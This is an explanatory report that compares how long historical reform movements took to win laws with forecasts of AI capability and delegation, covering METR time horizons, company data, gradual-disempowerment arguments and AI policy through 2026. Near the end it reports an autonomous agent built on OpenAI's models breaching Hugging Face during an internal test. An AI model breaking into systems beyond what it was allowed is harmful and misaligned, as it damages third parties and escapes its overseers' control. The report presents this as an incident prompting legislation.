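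If activists organize because a government has already begun to act, counting from the date they organized will make their movement look fast. George Stephen and his allies founded the Agency Committee in 1831, after the Whigs, who were friendlier to abolition, had taken office, and Parliament abolished slavery two years later. The National Organization for Women was founded two years after the ban on sex discrimination became law, so its time from organization to law would be minus two years.

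To judge whether a movement was worth joining, people need to know how much sooner a law passed because of it. President Johnson had ordered work on a voting rights bill before the Selma marches, so the marches may have brought the Voting Rights Act forward by months rather than years. Comparisons between American states come closest to measuring this effect, because states face similar national conditions but have movements of different strength. Some researchers have estimated each state's chance of passing a measure in a given year, including ratification of the Equal Rights Amendment. This method needs dozens of places that decide separately, so it doesn't work for a single national law like the Civil Rights Act.

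## How fast are work and decisions being handed to AI?

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, says that by August 2026 Claude was writing most of the company's code and leading about a quarter of its AI research. In July, only about one in five American firms used AI. Forecasts of when AI will be able to take over skilled work range from 2027 to about 2050.

Some of that range comes from treating capability, adoption and delegation as the same thing. Capability is what an AI system can do in a test, and adoption is how many people or firms use it. AI delegation is the handing of tasks and decisions to AI systems that act with limited supervision. A bank whose staff use AI to summarize loan applications has adopted AI, but it has delegated lending only if the system approves loans that nobody reviews.

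### How METR measures capability

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, expresses capability as a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. Pay skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and average the times of those who succeed.
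2. Run the AI on each task six times.
3. Fit a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the time a person needs.
4. Find the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent, or 80 percent for a stricter standard.

The curve is P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50 percent horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, a model with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours has an 80 percent chance of success on a four-hour task.

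The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. When AI systems succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. The professionals start each task without background knowledge, as a new hire would, so an experienced employee would often need less time.

METR's estimates of the horizon's growth rate depend on the starting year. These are the doubling times METR (2026) published in January, with the yearly growth they imply.

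| Models released | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The choice of period greatly affects a forecast. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would take another 11 months at the fastest of these rates and about two years at the slowest.

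METR's tasks are now too easy to measure the best models well. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its January set took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those, relying on estimates for the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. Cotra, a METR researcher, predicted in January that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, but by March she thought that was much too low. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

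The growth rate of AI time horizons is more reliable than any one model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling times changed by less than 10 percent. However, equal multiples of time may not be equal steps in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), tasks of two to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI, so a tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 was much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

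METR reported new tests in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did much worse on tasks that needed judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Epoch AI, a research group, likewise found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Time horizons are therefore a poor guide to when AI could take over decisions such as whom to hire or how to sentence a defendant.

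### What AI companies report about themselves

In June 2026, Anthropic published an essay on how far Claude was building its own successors. The Next Web covered it under the headline *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, while The Decoder's headline put the share at over 90 percent. Anthropic said the share was in the low single digits before February 2025. Google chief executive Sundar Pichai said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed.

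The share of code AI writes overstates delegation, because people may still decide what to build and check the result. At Anthropic, human review has become the main bottleneck. In September the company published a more direct measure of delegation, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. That share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

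*Research acceleration*, which OpenAI updated in November, estimates how often the company's agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks) finish research tasks without help.

| Human time the task would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they completed about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months, roughly in line with METR's trend. Success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain serious mistakes.

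The tasks AI can complete are much shorter if it must succeed 80 percent of the time rather than 50 percent. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Ramez Naam, uses company data to estimate the length of these tasks in real work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 41 and 33 times as long. The 80 percent standard is more relevant to delegation than the 50 percent one, but it is still low. An agent that succeeds at each step 80 percent of the time will finish a ten-step job without an error about 11 percent of the time.

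These figures come from companies that measure their own products, each using its own definitions, and that profit from selling them. The main outside check so far is METR's review of Anthropic, published on November 5. Four researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's researchers found Anthropic improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

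Anthropic's own index of test scores showed progress 1.9 times as fast. METR thought about 80 percent of the acceleration came from using AI in the research, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Anthropic's researchers told METR they still used the models mostly as assistants. In informal polls, staff estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

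Outsiders can't check METR's conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful. The conclusion is also disputed. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seemed to explain much of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributes the company's acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term research and computing investment, and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

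### Delegation in the wider economy

The share of US firms using AI rose from about 18 percent in November 2025 to 22 percent in July 2026, according to Census Bureau survey data reported in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). At that pace of half a percentage point a month, half of US firms would be using AI by early 2031, though adoption may well speed up, as it often does once a technology is familiar. The survey counts small and large firms equally, so it understates how many people work at firms that use AI.

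Large firms are further along. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found in August that 40 percent of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent.

Neither survey shows how much supervision the AI gets. Anthropic's records of how people use Claude give a slightly better indication. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reports that in early 2025 people had Claude do the task directly in 43 percent of cases and worked on it together with Claude in 57 percent. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reports that later that year, nearly eight in ten interactions by businesses were automated. Comparing the two figures doesn't show a trend, since the second covers only businesses, many of which build Claude into their own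 software. An automated request may also produce a draft that someone checks afterward. Anthropic's *Economic Research* found that Claude succeeded less often as the human time needed for a task rose, which gives firms a good reason to delegate short tasks first.

There is much less data on government decisions. US federal agencies listed more than 1,700 uses of AI in their 2024 inventory, but a list of projects can't show how many benefit claims or visa applications AI systems decide without an official's review.

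### What the forecasts predict

OpenAI has set a target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September it announced that it had met an earlier target, an automated "research intern," on time. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes the intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. People still set the priorities, and agents rarely did high-level planning.

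The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote the *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid AI progress and updates its forecasts several times a year. Its April update, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), defines an automated coder as AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the arrival of an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

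The group's November forecast concerns a harder milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had earlier given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, after METR's review of Anthropic, they all expect it in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance for 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

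In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts about artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts' median year for its arrival was 2050, and the median for superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, was 2047. Both dates assume that such AI arrives before 2100, which the panel gave a median chance of 80 percent. Combining that 80 percent with the experts' median year gives roughly a 40 percent chance of arrival by 2050, so the year by which they consider it more likely than not must be later.

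### Why forecasters disagree

Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 exists because the dates refer to different milestones. AI could do all of an AI company's research and still be worse than a good lawyer or teacher at their jobs. It would then count as a superhuman AI researcher but not as general intelligence.

Forecasters also disagree about how long a horizon an automated coder needs. In April, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required 80 percent horizon from three years to one year. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings his forecast date forward by about six months. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough.

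The biggest dispute is whether progress will speed itself up. Naam puts the 80 percent horizon of Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would take about nine doublings, or three years, to reach a working year of 2,000 hours in early 2029. The date would be earlier if AI makes AI research steadily faster, and later if shortages of computing power or human judgment slow progress.

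For comparison with the history of reform, the forecasts reduce to three ranges, counted from the end of 2026.

| Range | Years away | Dates | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1–2 | 2027–2028 | Lifland and colleagues; OpenAI's target |
| Middle | 3–8 | 2029–2034 | *AI 2027* delayed by the gap between tests and real work |
| Long | 21–24 | 2047–2050 | Forecasting Research Institute |

The middle range is a calculation, not anyone's median. Naam estimates that *AI 2027* overstated the length of real research tasks AI can now do by a factor of more than 100, or about seven doublings. Seven doublings would take a little over two years at four months each, or seven years at one year each, which would move a 2027 date to between about 2029 and 2034. The delay could be shorter because *AI 2027* expected a gap between tests and real work and may have allowed for some of it.

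All three ranges are for when AI gains a capability. Delegation could come later, because firms may take years to adopt a system that works, or earlier, because they can hand a task to a system that does it badly.

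## Would reform at the historical pace arrive in time for AI?

Most movements that won major laws did so decades after forming their first lasting organization, though their final campaigns took ten years or less. Forecasts of when AI will be able to take over research or skilled work range from one to 24 years away. Depending on which of these figures are compared, reform could arrive well before AI reaches that point or decades after.

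The table gives the four durations, in years, for the laws in the main histories. An asterisk marks a figure that depends on a contestable date.

| Law | Condition-to-law | Organization-to-law | Campaign-to-law | Law-to-enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of British slave trade, 1807 | 245* | 20 | 3* | 4* |
| End of British slavery, 1833 | 206* | 10* | 2* | 5 |
| Factory Act, 1833 | 62 | 2* | 2* | No clear date |
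| Ten Hours Act, 1847 | 76 | 16 | No clear date | 6 |
| Massachusetts hours law, 1874 | 84 | 29* | No clear date | 5 |
| Prohibition, 1919 | 119* | 50* | 5 | Never fully |
| Women's suffrage, 1920 | 144 or more* | 51 | 7* | 45* |
| Repeal of Prohibition, 1933 | 14 | 15 | 6 | Same day |
| Wagner Act, 1935 | 145 | 49* | 2* | 2 |
| Fair Labor Standards Act, 1938 | 148 | 52* | No clear date | 3 |
| Civil Rights Act, 1964 | 87* | 55 | 9* | 5 months to 10 years* |
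| Voting Rights Act, 1965 | 88* | 56 | 10* | 2* |

The campaign figure for the Factory Act starts with the short-time committees of 1831, and the Wagner Act figure starts with the strikes of 1933. Other reasonable starting dates would change several figures a lot. The figure for Prohibition, for example, would be 24 years instead of 50 if it started with the Anti-Saloon League's national expansion.

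The median time from organization to law is 39 years, but none of the 12 laws took between 30 and 48 years. The four British laws and the Massachusetts law took between two and 29 years. Six of the seven national American laws took between 49 and 56 years, and the seventh, repeal, took 15. The final campaigns varied less, lasting two to ten years, with a median of five.

### Why some researchers think reform would come too late

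*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and markets serve people reasonably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting and protesting. Governments and firms also need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they can't neglect people for long. If AI systems take over that work, both kinds of influence weaken.

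Strikers lose leverage when an employer can replace them with AI. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to citizens, much as states funded by oil do now. Automated surveillance could stop protests before they grow. Williamson thought defections from the army or police were one of the two things that won nonviolent campaigns, and an automated force wouldn't refuse orders.

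This can happen without anyone planning it. Firms and countries that keep people in charge fall behind those that don't, so each has a reason to delegate more to AI. Limits on AI also cost money, so firms have a reason to evade them and countries have a reason not to adopt them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect such limits to "serve mostly as stopgaps," although they think it is still possible to intervene.

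Delegation to AI may take years, while reform has often taken decades. Delegation may also weaken the strikes, taxes and votes through which people pressed for reform. People may get little warning. In a simple economic model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Workers in that situation would have the least to complain about just before they lost their bargaining power.

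The worry that reform would come too late is fairly common. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opposing arguments about AI risk, found five speakers who reasoned that AI would disrupt jobs faster than institutions could adapt. In an interview with Wiblin, David Duvenaud, who worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, compared ordinary citizens to the English aristocracy, which had land and political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth.

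In the simulation in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026), the human ability to govern falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years. Common safeguards, such as ways for people to challenge automated decisions, extend that to between 25 and 35 years. These numbers come from equations, not from observing any government, so they are weak evidence about dates. But if safeguards did add ten years or more, they would be well worth having as a stopgap.

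*Position* (2026) proposes a token tax, a charge on the small units of text that AI models process, and urges governments to pass it before they lose their incentive to do so. It claims in support that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is plainly wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Oil states are better evidence that governments can become less accountable to their citizens than that they leave them destitute. A token tax could also backfire. Congress protected the liquor trade for decades partly because it needed the tax revenue, and a government that depended on AI taxes would have a similar reason to protect AI companies.

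The histories support the claim that people win reforms partly because others depend on those people. Montgomery's bus company needed Black passengers, and the United States needed women's labor in the First World War. But most of the workers who won the Ten Hours Act couldn't vote, and landowners who resented the manufacturers helped them. People with little leverage can win if powerful groups are divided, and AI may not end such divisions.

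Two other objections concern the premises. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that technological progress will continue without interruption. Resistance could interrupt it, though, as with the factory acts, protest can start decades before protection arrives. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks why handing decisions to AI would be bad if the AI reliably does what people want. It also asks whether people could deal with gradual problems as they appear, which they may not be able to do with a sudden takeover. The historical durations help show whether people could respond in time, but they can't settle whether delegation would be harmful.

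### What are the odds of winning in time?

We can get a rough answer by assuming a constant hazard rate, meaning that a movement that hasn't yet won has the same chance of winning every year. If the median wait is m years, its chance of winning within t years is 1 − 2^(−t/m). The table uses three possible medians. British abolition took 46 years, from 1787 to 1833. The civil rights movement took nine years, from the Montgomery bus boycott to the Civil Rights Act. Nonviolent campaigns against governments take about three years if they keep going. The first two figures are each based on a single case, not a median of many.

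| Median wait | Chance each year | Within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 8 years | Within 24 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 years | 1.5% | 3% | 7% | 11% | 30% |
| 9 years | 7.4% | 14% | 32% | 46% | 84% |
| 3 years | 21% | 37% | 69% | 84% | Over 99% |

The columns for two, eight and 24 years match the upper ends of the short, middle and long forecast ranges. If AI can take over skilled work within two years, reform will probably be late at any of these rates. If it takes 24 years, a movement with a nine-year median will probably win in time, but one with a 46-year median probably won't.

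These odds are too high for a new movement if the medians come only from movements that won. In Gamson's sample, 49 percent of groups won new advantages. If the same share of AI campaigns eventually win, and the winners take a median of nine years, a new campaign has about a 16 percent chance of winning within five years, instead of 32 percent.

Campaign-to-law times are also biased because a campaign can be identified as the final one only after it has won. Prohibitionists forced contests in three-quarters of the states in the 1880s, and anyone who took that for their last push would have been wrong by about 30 years. The current campaigns on AI may also be early ones.

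### What has happened since March 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, published an open letter asking companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The table lists the main responses to AI from then to December 2026. A step counts as a movement success only if ordinary citizens organized for it and it brought them a benefit they sought.

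| Date | Step | Legal force | Movement success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Open letter asking for a pause | None | No |
| August 2024 | EU AI Act enters into force | Binding, in stages | Unclear |
| September 2025 | California requires safety frameworks and incident reports | Binding from January 2026 | Partial at most |
| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Partial at most |
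| July 2026 | Illinois law on the largest AI models | Yearly audits from 2028 | Partial at most |
| July 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier" open letter | None | No |
| September 2026 | White House accord with six companies | Voluntary | No |
| November 2026 | Local limits on data centers | Binding locally | Yes |

The 2023 letter got wide attention, but the companies didn't pause. The 2026 letter was also a request. Open letters can help put an issue on the agenda, but neither letter gave anyone a new legal protection.

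The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, almost two years before campaigners published their first letter in 2023, so the letter can't have started the process. Campaigners did lobby over the Act's content. The Act is a collective benefit whose cause is uncertain, and counting from the letter would make it look as if campaigners had won it in 17 months.

The American state laws have a better claim. California's governor vetoed a broader bill in 2024 and signed a narrower one a year later, about two and a half years after the first letter. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that the Illinois law follows the California and New York ones and covers models that earn more than $500 million a year. These laws mostly require companies to disclose and report, and none limits how much work or how many decisions people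 may hand to AI. Advocacy groups supported the laws, but it is unclear whether organizing by ordinary citizens got them passed. They resemble Dolben's Act of 1788, which regulated slave ships 19 years before Parliament banned the trade.

Some of the newest laws also had the industry's support. California's governor signed two bills on September 9, 2026 that set up a system for independent AI auditors. OpenAI backed both, while a software trade association opposed them, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). New York passed a law in October that restricts chatbot features that imitate companionship for minors. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026).

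President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House accord on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. On December 3 officials met the companies to set dates. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. The accord might become a case of what Gamson calls preemption (gains without acceptance), but only if it delivers the gains.

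The votes on data centers are the clearest successes. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures and chose new limits or requirements in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that more than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives and that 77 percent of voters rejected data center development. The group Data Center Resistance estimated that technology companies and their allies outspent the local citizen campaigns by about 100 to one nationwide.

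Mother Jones describes the winning measures as bans and halts, but the legal analysis found that many are narrower. Some apply only to sites that use more than 25 megawatts, and some last only 180 days. State law may also protect projects that already have approval. Voters were mostly concerned with electricity bills, water and pollution, so these are victories against data centers more than against AI delegation.

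Congress had passed no general AI safety law by December 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by September 17. Democrats won both chambers in November, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

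Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government still makes the scope and timing of any AI laws uncertain. AI reached the agenda, the first of the four stages of making a law, less than four years after the first letter. But the women's suffrage amendment was on the agenda in 1878, and Congress didn't pass it until 1919.

### Do existing organizations shorten the wait?

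Existing organizations can save a campaign years of preparation, as churches did for the Montgomery boycotters. The opposition to data centers grew partly from Black-led environmental groups in Memphis that challenged xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over pollution from its facility there. In Joliet, Illinois, where nearly 80 percent of voters chose restrictions, residents had long been fighting pollution from warehouses and trucks. The campaign won local limits across the country a little over two years after xAI announced the Memphis site in June 2024.

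People affected by delegated decisions will be harder to organize. A data center's neighbors can meet, but people whose loan applications an AI system rejected don't know one another and may not know that AI was involved. Unions are an exception because they already represent workers whose jobs are at risk. A union campaign to limit automation could reasonably take closer to two to ten years, the range for campaign-to-law times. A new movement for people subject to automated decisions would probably take as long as the organization-to-law times, which were usually around 50 years for national American laws.

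### Do agencies, existing laws or crises speed things up?

Officials have often responded quickly when they already had the power to act. President Roosevelt banned discrimination in defense jobs five months after Randolph proposed his march, and a federal agency banned segregated bus stations four months after the Freedom Rides began. In a recent AI example, on November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department used its existing export powers to issue a rule against a loophole that let Chinese AI developers rent restricted chips through foreign data centers. The rule came nine days after a newspaper investigation into the department's approvals of chip buyers, and was a response to scandal and national security worries rather than to a movement.

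The president has used existing powers more lightly on AI companies at home. On the same day as the accord, he signed an order telling federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." The order imposes no obligations on private parties, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026).

Existing laws can also hinder reform. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a federal AI safety bill, would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in several areas. A revised outline from one of its sponsors would let stricter state laws stand. The original version could have left campaigners with a weaker national law in place of stronger state ones.

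Goldstone's finding that successes cluster in crises gives more reason to expect fast reform. Suppose a movement has a 1 percent chance of winning in an ordinary year and a 15 percent chance in a crisis year. Its chance of winning within five ordinary years is about 5 percent, but if two of the five are crisis years, it rises to about 30 percent. Gradual delegation to AI might not produce a crisis, which is part of what worries Kulveit and colleagues.

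In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Homeland Security Department order companies to slow or shut down their most powerful systems. The bill was still in committee four months later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

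The kill switch bill probably wouldn't have covered the breach, which began in an internal test of an unreleased model. The bill applies to systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. A crisis can get a bill introduced within days, but legislators in a hurry may miss the problem, and a law that misses it can take years to fix. Parliament's first factory act, passed in 1802, covered only apprentices, and mills soon began replacing them with children the act didn't protect.

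### Does slow adoption buy time?

Slow adoption probably gives reformers more time. About one in five American firms used AI in mid-2026, and in many of those, people still did most of the work. Kulveit and colleagues noted that American workers had received about 60 percent of national income for more than a century. As long as the share stays near that level, governments need workers' taxes and strikes can still cost employers money. A steep fall in the share would be an early sign that the too-late argument was right.

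But some of the damage could start before AI takes over the work. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment," in which firms stop training people, and people stop learning skills, because they expect AI to do the job soon. Leverage could therefore fall faster than adoption figures suggest. Slow adoption also delays the harms that persuade people to organize, so a movement may not be able to use all the extra years.

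AI companies are delegating their own research to AI much faster than most firms are delegating anything, and few outsiders can affect that work by striking or boycotting. The ballot measures matter because the companies still need electricity, land and local permits, and voters in a small town can refuse the data center that a training run needs.

### How many years does enforcement add?

Enforcement usually adds several years. Most laws in the table with an enforcement date took two to six years to be enforced, and the Nineteenth Amendment took 45 years to reach many Black women in the South. A movement that needs its law in force within eight years, and expects enforcement to take five, has three years to win. If the median time to win is nine years, its chance of winning in time is 21 percent, compared with 46 percent if it had all eight years.

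The AI laws have shorter official delays, though an official date marks only when a duty begins. California's 2025 law took effect about three months after the governor signed it. Illinois companies must have independent audits each year from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*. California has until January 1, 2029 to set up its register of AI auditors, more than two years after the governor signed the law. If Lieu's bill passed, the government would have 90 days to write the rules, compared with the 31 years between Britain's first factory act and its first salaried inspectors.

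Inspectors of AI companies would also need access and expertise, and companies may change their systems faster than auditors can learn to assess them. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no major slowdown. If they are right, it will arrive before Illinois requires its first audit and at least a year before California must have its register ready.
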